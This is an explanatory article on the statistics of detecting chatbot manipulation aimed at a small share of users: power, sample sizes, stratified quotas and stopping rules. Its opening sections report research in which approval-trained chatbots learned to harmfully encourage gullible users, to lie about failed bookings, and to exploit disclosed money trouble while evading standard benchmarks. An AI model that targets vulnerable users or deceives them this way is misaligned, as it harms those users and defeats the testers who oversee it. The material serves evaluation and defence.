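# How many simulated users it takes to detect chatbot manipulation aimed at a small share of users

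## Manipulation aimed at a few users, and the statistics used to look for it

A chatbot manipulates a user when it steers them by exploiting a weakness, such as a need for approval or a worry about money, instead of giving honest reasons. One way to test for this is to have a second language model play users in many conversations and count the conversations that contain manipulation. This works well if the chatbot treats everybody alike, but badly if it manipulates only a small share of users, whom it recognises from what they write or from stored notes about them, because it then behaves well with most simulated users. Working out how many simulated users a tester needs in that case, and which ones, is largely a statistical problem.

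Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users, 2% of whom would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users in harmful behaviour but still treated the other 98% properly.

### How training on approval produces targeting

Developers usually finish a chatbot's training with feedback from paid raters. Users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are an attractive substitute because they cost nothing and track satisfaction. Williams and colleagues simulated a training loop built on such votes. In each round, the chatbot answers a batch of users, and a language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. An update then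 makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, and the next round starts with the updated chatbot. The rating serves as the reward, the quantity that training tries to increase, and the loop never checks whether a reply helped the user.

The 2% result comes from a setting called therapy-talk, in which a user brings a problem to a therapy chatbot. The problems cover twelve topics, including drinking, gambling, theft and violence. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 3,200 openings for each topic and each of two kinds of user, 76,800 in all. Each opening has a message and a profile, which the chatbot sees as its "memory" of the user. The profile lists age, occupation, history and character traits. For exploitable users (the paper's word is "gameable"), the traits suggest gullibility or overdependence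 on the chatbot. For the other users, they suggest independence. The two kinds of user also rate the chatbot's replies differently. In the overspending topic, the researchers told the rating model that an exploitable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll says the other users reward replies that are compassionate but set boundaries.

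Suppose 2% of users prefer harmful encouragement and the rest prefer sound advice, and every user rates the kind of reply they prefer 9 and the other kind 3. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 3 = 8.88, while one that encourages everyone averages 3.12. Only a chatbot that uses each user's traits to choose the reply they prefer reaches 9. A developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the increase from 8.88 to 9. But training works on individual conversations, and in those with exploitable users, harmful encouragement scores six points higher than sound advice.

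The researchers gave the model trained with 2% exploitable users two profiles of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The profiles differed only in his character traits. When the traits described a man receptive to feedback, the chatbot praised him for facing the harm and suggested looking for the causes of his stress. When they described a man who thinks the chatbot is infallible, it called his staff and family weak and advised him to assert his dominance.

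The researchers trained with every user exploitable and with mixed populations in which as few as 2% were. *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, their post about the study on the forum LessWrong, reports that harm toward exploitable users hardly changed with the group's share. It suggests that the absolute number of examples matters more than the percentage. If so, even a small group is at risk when the training data is large, because 2% of a million rated conversations is still 20,000 examples to learn from.

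The cue a chatbot uses to pick its targets can also be arbitrary. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, describe follow-up runs in which half the users were exploitable. In one run, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Other runs had no profiles. In the two hardest, the opening messages differed subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type largely from a second message. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Such imprecise targeting is easier to detect because it also affects ordinary users. Precise targeting by an arbitrary trait is harder to detect because a tester has no reason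 to check for that trait.

### Manipulating everyone and manipulating some

In another of the study's settings, users ask a chatbot to book a flight or a table, the booking tool fails, and the users cannot see the failure. Admitting the error gets poor ratings, so the chatbot learns to claim success or to talk the user out of the booking. Carroll distinguishes weaknesses that everybody shares, such as not seeing what the chatbot does, from weaknesses that only some users have. Training on user approval can teach a chatbot to exploit both. But the booking lie works on any user, so almost any simulated customer will elicit it, and a tester who runs a few dozen bookings should see it.

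The therapy-talk behaviour depends on the user. Its rate is high among people who show the cue and close to zero among everyone else, and the figure for the whole population combines the two. Conditional manipulation differs from personalised wording. In another setting, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever political view the user's question implied. Socialists and conservatives got different answers, but the chatbot flattered both, so the behaviour was general. Testing becomes difficult when the manipulation occurs with only some users.

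### What standard benchmarks picked up

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on three public benchmarks of the kind a developer might rely on. The first measures how much a user's stated opinion shifts the model's accuracy on 1,070 quiz questions. The second measures how much the praise in the model's feedback on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions changes when the user claims, for example, to have written the piece. In the third, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better on all three.

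| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user feedback | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with safety data mixed into training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

On these scores, the 2% model is indistinguishable from the untrained one or slightly better. The last row is more worrying, because mixing standard safety examples into the training improved all three scores without reducing the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk.

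The benchmarks miss the manipulation for two reasons. First, their poems and quiz questions are very different from a gambler asking for permission, so the scores respond only weakly even to the model that learned to encourage everybody. One score did not move, and the other two rose by 0.06 and 0.07. Second, no benchmark prompt contains the character traits that trigger the behaviour in the 2% model, so ten times as many prompts would only have measured the same scores more precisely. In the comments under the LessWrong post, the researchers guessed that adding the traits to every prompt would produce far more sycophantic and toxic scores, but they had not yet tried it.

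### How far the finding carries

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users, the cue and the users' preference for bad advice, and the simulated ratings followed that preference more consistently than real people's ratings would. The chatbot in the 2% experiment was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The researchers also ran their main settings on three Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They present the results as evidence that such behaviour can emerge, and leave the question of how often it does to experiments in real use. They reasonably defend the simulation by noting that their argument requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful validation.

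Studies with real raters support part of this account. The paper cites a concurrent user study by Wen and others (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions. The models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that work on people in general. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small number of malicious votes from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers to everyone. This makes it more plausible that a few users' votes can shape a model, but it is not evidence that models target particular users.

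In the closest evidence from current models, the manipulation has a different cause, an instruction hidden from the customer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini-3.6-Flash, as customer-service assistants. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they recorded which option a model recommended without the hidden instruction, then instructed it to sell the other one. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed only in one sentence, which said either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. Fourteen models pushed the hidden goal, and twelve used disclosed distress or money trouble to do it.

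Across the nine open-source models, the instruction raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their matched controls, and by 6.7 points more for customers in distress. For the newest Gemini model, the two differences were 21.6 and 19.4 points. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini used money trouble less than it used the control sentence. So many current models treat people differently because of one disclosed sentence when an operator gives them a motive. These models were following an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on users' votes would be enough to give them that motive.

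A user doesn't have to disclose anything outright, either. *Social Priors* (2026) cites work by Cheng and others (2026) that traces sycophancy to assumptions a model makes about the user, often without stating them. The most common assumption is that the user wants validation.

### The terms of a test

In the example used from here on, a chatbot behaves manipulatively toward 2% of its users, the *affected group*, and 20% of this group's conversations contain manipulation. The group's share of all users, π, is therefore 0.02. The 20% is an assumption, well below the 75% in the follow-up runs and close to the effects for the newest Gemini model.

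A *persona* is a written description of a user, which a language model plays when it talks to the chatbot under test. For example, one of the therapy-talk profiles describes a 49-year-old IT manager with high blood pressure who has repeatedly failed to quit smoking and tends to follow suggestions without questioning them. The chatbot can react only to the information it receives, so if the model playing this man never shows his suggestibility, the conversation can't test whether the chatbot targets suggestible users. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the profile to the chatbot directly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly puts a one-paragraph description in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. It then compares the model's answers with those it gives when the description is missing or mismatched.

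A *conversation* is one exchange between a persona and the chatbot that starts from a particular opening. The IT manager has one conversation when he asks whether it is too late to quit smoking and another when he asks how to cope with younger colleagues. A *repeat* is another run of the same persona with the same opening. Chatbot output is partly random, so in five repeats of the smoking question the chatbot might give four sound answers and one telling him to keep smoking.

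The *harm rate*, h, is the probability that one conversation with a member of the affected group contains the manipulation, here 0.2. If each of five repeat conversations carries that risk independently, the probability that none contains manipulation is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A few good answers are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot does not manipulate a given persona. The harm rate also does not measure whether the manipulation succeeds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with people in the US, the UK and India. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of one result, how readily a model manipulates does not reliably predict how well the manipulation works.

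A *sample* is the set of users a tester examines to represent all the users the tester cares about. If 2% of a chatbot's users are affected, fifty personas drawn at random from all its users would include one affected person on average. But 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36, so more than a third of such samples would include nobody from the affected group. A tester with one of those samples could run a thousand repeats per persona and still miss the manipulation.

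*Power* is the probability that a test detects a problem of a stated size when the problem exists. For example, a tester might run ten independent conversations using a persona known to be in the affected group, and fail the chatbot if the judge (the person or model labelling the conversations) flags at least one as manipulative. If the harm rate is 20% and the judge catches every case, the power is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At a harm rate of 5%, the power of the same test is about 40%, so a claim of high power means little unless the tester states the harm rate it assumes.

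A *false alarm* happens when a harmless chatbot fails the test. Judges flag some harmless conversations by mistake, especially when they cannot see who the user is. The *background rate*, b, is the share of conversations with users outside the affected group that get flagged, rightly or wrongly. With b at 1%, ten conversations with a harmless chatbot produce at least one flag about 10% of the time. Requiring two flags before failing the chatbot reduces false alarms to 0.4%. A stricter rule always reduces power on the same data, in this case from 89% to 62% at the 20% harm rate.

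When a test finds no manipulation, a *confidence bound* is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations, each with a different randomly chosen user, and finds no manipulation. If 3% of all conversations were manipulative, this result would occur only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the upper bound at 95% confidence is roughly 3%. The rate in the running example is far lower, since 20% of the conversations of 2% of the users is 0.4% of all conversations. The bound also applies only to the kind of user in the sample. If a thousand conversations with personas who never show the cue contain no manipulation, the harm rate among users who do show it could still be anything up to 100%.

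## Setting the rate to detect and sizing a random sample of users

A tester who does not know which users a chatbot targets can draw users at random, hold one conversation with each and look for manipulation. In the running example, this takes about 750 users if the judge makes no mistakes and only the affected group receives manipulation. If the judge also flags 1% of conversations with users outside that group, and the tester wants to show that this chatbot is worse than another, it takes about 12,800 users per chatbot. Because the number depends heavily on what the tester wants to claim, the tester has to choose the claim before the first run.

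### Choices before the first run

The tester needs a definition of harm. In therapy-talk, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned both to encourage a user's harmful habit and to leave out its negative consequences. On the same conversations, a tester who counts only open encouragement will measure a lower harm rate than one who also counts omissions. Kaur (2026) argues more generally, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that a harm rate depends on the model, the method of provoking the harm, and the rule for scoring it. A broad definition raises h, which makes the problem easier to detect, but it usually raises the background rate too.

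The tester also has to decide whether to count users or conversations. If each user has ten independent conversations, 89% of the affected group will meet manipulation at least once. These people are 1.8% of all users, but only 0.4% of all conversations contain manipulation. Kaur gives an example of the problem with mixing units. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports a response more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce such a response (the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%) but not the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

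The choice of unit can change which model looks safer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) repeatedly sampled five safety-trained open models' answers to 313 harmful requests. Some harmful answers appeared only after thousands of samples, and counting the requests that ever produced a harmful answer could change the models' ranking. If each user has only one conversation, the number of users equals the number of conversations, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

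The tester next chooses the smallest problem the test must catch, stated as values for π and h. These values should depend on how much harm would follow from missing it. In the running example, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would have 4,000 manipulative ones, and its developer can ask whether half or a tenth of that would be tolerable. Testers sometimes take the effect size from a pilot instead. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends this for studies in which people choose between two models' answers. After a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, the tester computes n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. If the pilot win rate is 56%, the tester needs about 731 judgments for 90% power. Even in these studies the pilot is imprecise, because 50 judgments leave the win rate uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. A pilot of this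 size is useless for rare manipulation, because 100 random users would show no case 67% of the time in the running example.

Last, the tester chooses which claim the test should support. One genuine case is enough to prove that a chatbot manipulates somebody. Showing that the rate is below some limit takes many conversations with few cases or none. Showing that one model is worse than another, or that one group of users fares worse than another, takes enough data on both to rule out chance. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, target rates and decision criteria before they decide on a release. Otherwise they can wait for the results and then pick a target that the test met.

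### The chance of seeing at least one case

Suppose for now that nobody outside the affected group receives manipulation and that the judge makes no errors. Each conversation with a randomly drawn user is then a case with probability πh and harmless with probability 1 − πh. If the tester draws n users independently, all n conversations are harmless with probability (1 − πh)ⁿ. The probability of at least one case is

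1 − (1 − πh)ⁿ.

In the running example πh is 0.004. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none, 0.996ⁿ, has to fall to 5%, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.996 ≈ 747.4, or 748 users. An 80% chance requires 402 users, and a 99% chance requires 1,149.

Including an affected user in the sample is much easier than catching the manipulation. If 2% of users are affected, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. But the sample would include only about three affected users on average, each with a 20% chance of being manipulated in a single conversation, so the tester would have a 45% chance of seeing any manipulation. More conversations with the same users would help, but less than the same number with new users, because conversations with one user are correlated.

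The table gives the number of random users needed for a 95% chance of at least one case.

| Affected share of users (π) | h = 50% | h = 20% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 119 | 299 | 1,197 |
| 2% | 299 | 748 | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 1,197 | 2,995 | 11,982 |

Several entries repeat because only the product of π and h matters in this design. Detecting a chatbot that manipulates 2% of users in a fifth of their conversations takes the same sample size as detecting one that manipulates 0.4% of users in every conversation, and the tester could not use the results to distinguish the two.

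### What a clean result establishes

When the tester finds no case in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate, p, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 748 clean conversations, the rule gives 0.401%, and the exact bound is 0.400%. For ten, it gives 30%, and the exact bound is 26%, so the rule is best used for samples above about 30.

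Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded doctors of the rule when surgeons were claiming zero mortality in their series of endoscopic operations. AI researchers can make the same mistake. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools were meant to fail at random at set rates. At each of the three lowest rates, the researchers ran 30 groups of 50 trials, and no tool failed in any of the 90 groups. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 50 trials pass without a failure 95% of the time. On an overall curve, the effect under study would have seemed to disappear at low rates, even though the event that triggers it had never occurred at those rates.

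The bound applies to πh, not to h, the harm rate inside the affected group. If the group makes up 2% of users, 748 clean conversations limit h to about 20%. If it makes up 0.2%, they put no limit on h at all. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three within subgroups, such as age groups. If the group makes up 2% of users, a tester who could recognise its members would find about 15 among the 748, and 15 clean conversations give an exact bound on h of 18%. Setting a fixed quota for that group would tighten this bound with far fewer conversations than enlarging the random sample.

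The sample must also be drawn at random from the chatbot's real users. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, so finding no failures on them does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. Personas that a language model invents from scratch could be just as unrepresentative of real users. Basing personas on a random sample of logged conversations comes closer to the random sampling that the formula assumes.

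How much a clean result should change the tester's mind depends on which kinds of chatbot the tester is comparing. The chatbot in the running example has a 5% chance of passing 748 conversations cleanly, and a chatbot that never manipulates passes every time, so a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the harmless one by 20. Kaur derives the factor a tester should demand from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two kinds of chatbot are equally likely before the test, the result has to multiply the odds by 100. For the running example, that takes 1,149 clean conversations.

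Kaur's own figures are for a harder task, distinguishing a harm rate from half that rate. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes 458 prompts with no harmful output to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate, and 915 to shift them a hundredfold. Under this comparison, even one harmful output in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. That reasoning is sound for a claim about rates, but one confirmed case refutes a claim that the chatbot never manipulates anyone.

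### How the average dilutes the problem

With a background rate b of 1%, the judge flags some conversations outside the affected group as well. Let 20% now be the share of the affected group's conversations that the judge flags for any reason. A chatbot that treats everyone alike then has a flag rate of 1%. For the chatbot in the running example, the overall rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%.

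A twentyfold difference inside the group amounts to only 0.38 percentage points in the overall flag rate. In 748 conversations, the judge would flag about 7.5 on average for the harmless chatbot and 10.3 for the manipulative one, and chance typically moves such counts by about three. The harmless chatbot would receive no flags in fewer than one test in a thousand, so the zero-case formula no longer works on raw flags.

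The tester's options depend on where the background comes from. If it consists of the judge's false alarms, someone can read the ten or so flagged conversations and keep only the genuine cases. The calculation with 748 users then holds again, as long as the judge misses nothing. But if ordinary users do receive some manipulation, reading the conversations doesn't solve the problem, because every case is genuine and the tester still has to show that the chatbot with targeting produces more of them.

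The usual approximation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of users per model as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much single observations vary. With rates of 1% and 1.38%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0136) / 0.0038², or roughly 12,800 users per model.

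The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the number of users needed grows quickly as the affected group shrinks. If the affected share falls from 2% to 1%, the zero-case design needs 1,497 users, about twice as many, and the comparison needs about 47,000 per model.

A tester who already knew the background rate could skip the second sample. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the one-sample version of the formula, which tests a sample against a known rate, and reports that detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 185 items and a rise from 5% to 8% takes 477. For a rise from 1% to 1.38%, the same formula gives about 5,950 users. This advantage is largely theoretical, because measuring a 1% background rate precisely enough itself takes thousands of conversations.

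Lee warns against treating an inconclusive comparison as evidence that two models are equal. With 1,000 users per model, a tester has only about a 12% chance of detecting the difference in the running example, and so should expect to find "no significant difference" whether or not the chatbot targets anyone.

### Comparing inside the affected group

If the tester compares 20% with 1% directly, the difference is 19 percentage points, and the same approximate formula gives only 37 conversations per arm. The two arms could be affected users talking to two different chatbots, or affected and ordinary users talking to the same one.

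The approximation is unreliable at that size. It assumes that observed rates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but an arm with a 1% rate produces an average of 0.37 flags in 37 conversations, and none at all 69% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that when there are no flags, the standard interval has zero width, as if the rate were known to be exactly zero. An exact 95% interval for no flags in 37 conversations reaches up to 9.5%. The paper's simulations show that the problem persists in larger samples. With 100 observations, standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single rate, the paper recommends a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that works well near zero.

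The tester can compare the arms with Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of flags as given and calculates how often chance would split them at least that unevenly. With 37 conversations per arm and no flags in one arm, five flags in the other give a two-sided p-value of 0.054, so the tester needs six. The test's power at this size is about 67%, and reaching the intended 80% takes 44 conversations per arm. That is still a small test if the tester can already recognise the affected users, but a random sample would need about 2,200 people to include 44 of them.

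### What eight safety suites could show

Kaur calculated the power of eight public safety suites and their chance of giving a harmful model a clean result. Power here is the chance of detecting that a new model's harm rate is 0.5% when the old model's was 1%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table below shows four of the suites. Its last three columns are calculated from (1 − p)ⁿ, and the middle one of these uses the running example's overall rate.

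| Suite | Prompts | Power to show a halving from 1% | Clean result at a 1% harm rate | Clean result at 0.4% | Clean result at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 36.7% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 20.1% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 12.2% |

None of the eight suites has enough prompts for 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 in a two-sided test. But a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If a model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench, that can therefore support the claim that its harm rate on such prompts is below 1%, but AdvBench can't reliably show that the rate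 has halved.

Bounding a rate is easier than comparing two rates because the tester only has to distinguish the rate from zero. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate produces 5.2 harmful outputs on average and almost always produces at least one. To compare that model with one that has a 0.5% rate, the tester has to distinguish an average of 5.2 from an average of 2.6, and both counts vary from run to run. The standard deviation of their difference is about 2.8, which is larger than the average difference of 2.6.

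The tester can make the easier claim only if none of the prompts produces a harmful output. A model with a true rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit, but it will produce no harmful outputs in 299 prompts only 22% of the time. A developer who wants such models to pass needs a larger sample and a rule that tolerates a few harmful outputs.

At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them, and treated the prompts as independent. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. So the percentages describe what tests of these sizes could detect, not the quality of the suites.

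The difference between bounding and comparing also matters in drug-safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned for 1,250 patients on a painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would have bounded the risk at 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 such events in a group of this kind anyway, so zero events was an unlikely result. They added a control group of similar size and planned for another 10,000 patients from a different period.

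A tester can also get more from each trial by using a method that separates unsafe from safe models more sharply. Kaur imagines a campaign in which an expert adapts each message to the last reply, and which succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The campaign counts as a single trial even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies before it. A method that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

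### Looking at the results before the end

Testers naturally look at results as they come in. If there is no background and someone confirms every case, this does no harm when the aim is to detect manipulation, because one confirmed case is enough to show it and the tester can stop. In the running example, a tester who stops at the first case or after 748 users needs only about 238 conversations on average. However, stopping at the first case gives a poor estimate of the rate. If that case appears in the 40th conversation, the estimate is 2.5%, more than six times the true rate.

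Stopping early because nothing has turned up is more dangerous. A chatbot like the one in the running example has a 30% chance of not showing the behaviour in the first 300 conversations. Repeating the whole test and publishing only the best result has a similar effect. If a developer does this with ten runs of the 748-user test, the manipulative chatbot has a 40% chance of producing at least one clean report.

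In a comparison between two models, repeated looks at the accumulating data increase false alarms. Each look is another opportunity for a significant difference to appear by chance, so a tester who stops at the first one will often be wrong. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson, a statistician, quantified this for doctors. Ten looks, each at the 5% level, raise the overall false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. Using a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%.

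*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. When each arm had 143 patients, 45 did well in one arm and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference. By the end of the trial the arms were much larger but the gap was still 16 patients, so the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

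A stopping rule fixes in advance when the tester may look at the data and how strong the evidence must be each time. For five evenly spaced looks, the Pocock rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is very strict at first and ends at about 0.04, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Alpha-spending rules divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the looks according to how much of the data has come in, so the looks don't have to happen at exact times. A tester can also stop for futility, when a significant result has become unlikely. Ciolino and colleagues note that futility stopping alone doesn't increase false alarms but does reduce power. A tester searching for rare manipulation would therefore miss it more often.

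Newer methods let the tester check the results after every conversation. They use the e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the tester bets against the hypothesis that the chatbot is harmless, with a flag rate of 1%, and in favour of the running example's 1.38%. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Each flagged conversation multiplies the stake by 1.38/1 = 1.38, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 98.62/99 ≈ 0.996. If the chatbot is harmless, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this method is equivalent to a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, with that test's lower limit for accepting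 the hypothesis removed.

For the manipulative chatbot, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 4,600 conversations on average. The guarantee holds only if the assumed background rate is correct. If the true rate is 1.2%, the stake tends to grow even for a harmless chatbot, which would eventually fail the test.

Much recent work on stopping rules for AI evaluations aims to reduce computation, and rules designed for that purpose can fail on rare events. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used records from 206 vision-language models and found that a tester who accepts a margin of ±2.5 points can skip 80% of the test items. That margin is reasonable for an accuracy score but too wide for the running example, where the entire effect is 0.38 points. Their method also assumes independent observations and roughly bell-shaped statistics, and the statistics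 are not bell-shaped when an arm has only a few flags.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) proposes ending a test once a 97% interval is narrower than five percentage points. With independent conversations, a uniform prior and no flags, the simplest form of this rule would end a test after 81 conversations, and the chatbot in the running example would go undetected 72% of the time. Pilditch adds a safeguard for this problem. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the rule treats the interval as five times its actual width. With the safeguard, the same test runs to 416 conversations and misses the chatbot 19% of the time. The savings of 57% to 97% in Pilditch's main experiment come from settings where the lowest success rate was about 5%, so the safeguard never applied. For targeted manipulation, a tester should set the minimum number of conversations from πh and stop earlier only for a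 confirmed case.

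## Testing more users from the groups most at risk

Only about 15 of the 748 users in the random sample belong to the affected group, so a tester who can recognise the group, or write personas who belong to it, can skip the rest. With 14 affected personas and one conversation each, the chance that every conversation is harmless is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so the test finds at least one case 95.6% of the time. With 13 personas, the detection rate is 94.5%, just short of 95%.

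Like the figure of 748, this assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge flags 1% of harmless conversations, the tester can allow for that by requiring two flags before failing the chatbot. The test then needs 22 personas to reach 95% power, and a harmless chatbot fails only 2% of the time.

Fourteen clean conversations show that the harm rate in the group is at most about 19%, so manipulation of this group can make up at most 0.39% of all conversations. A clean random sample of 748 conversations gives almost the same limit, 0.40%, but that limit covers manipulation of any user, including those in groups nobody has thought of.

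### From quotas to a population rate

Testing extra users from one group distorts the overall average, and *stratified sampling* is the standard way to correct this. The tester divides all users into groups, with each user in exactly one. The tester then sets a quota for each group, draws that many personas at random from the group and runs the conversations. To get a rate for the whole population, the tester multiplies each group's rate by the group's share of real users and adds the results.

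Suppose a tester runs 100 personas from the affected group and 900 from everyone else, and the judge flags 20 of the first group and 9 of the second. The raw flag rate is 2.9%, more than twice the true rate of 1.38%. To get the true rate, the tester weights each group's flag rate by its share of users, 2% for the affected group and 98% for everyone else.

Each group also contributes separately to the uncertainty. If W is a group's share of users, n its quota and S the standard deviation of a single result, the variance of the weighted rate is the sum of W²S²/n over the groups. For a yes-or-no label with rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 for the affected group and about 0.1 for the others. The standard error in this example is 0.33 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.0%.

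The weights have to match the unit the tester is counting. If the affected group is 2% of users and its members have twice as many conversations as other users, the group accounts for 3.9% of conversations. The judge would then flag about 1.7% of all conversations.

Detection inside a group doesn't depend on the weights. If the affected group is actually 4% of users, the overall flag rate is 1.76% and the tester's estimate of 1.38% is too low, but a test with 14 affected personas still has a 95.6% chance of detecting the manipulation. A tester who knows the group's size only roughly can therefore run a good detection test, but should treat the estimated overall rate with caution.

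### Quotas for an average and quotas for detection

How many of 1,000 personas should come from the affected group? For the most precise overall rate, the answer depends on two properties of each group. An error in a large group's rate shifts the total more than the same error in a small group's, and a group whose results vary a lot needs more observations. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best split in 1934. In the form that Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply to the evaluation of AI models, each group's quota is proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

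n_g = n × W_g S_g / (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …).

In the running example with a background rate of 1%, the product is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 for the affected group and 0.98 × 0.0995 = 0.0975 for everyone else. The affected group therefore makes up 0.008/0.1055, or 7.6%, of the sample. That is almost four times its share of the population, but only 76 personas.

The table compares this split with two simpler ones. Proportional quotas match each group's share of the population, and equal quotas assign the same number of simulated users to every group. The last column gives the lowest harm rate at which the test would have a 95% chance of producing at least one genuine case in the affected group, assuming the judge misses none.

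| Quotas | Affected personas | Other personas | Standard error of overall rate | Standard error of rate in affected group | Lowest harm rate caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 980 | 0.36 points | 8.9 points | 13.9% |
| Neyman | 76 | 924 | 0.33 points | 4.6 points | 3.9% |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.44 points | 1.8 points | 0.6% |

Neyman quotas estimate the overall rate only slightly more precisely than proportional quotas. Equal quotas make the estimate about a third less precise than Neyman quotas, but they would detect a harm rate one-sixth as high. For a tester looking for targeted manipulation, that is usually worth the lost precision.

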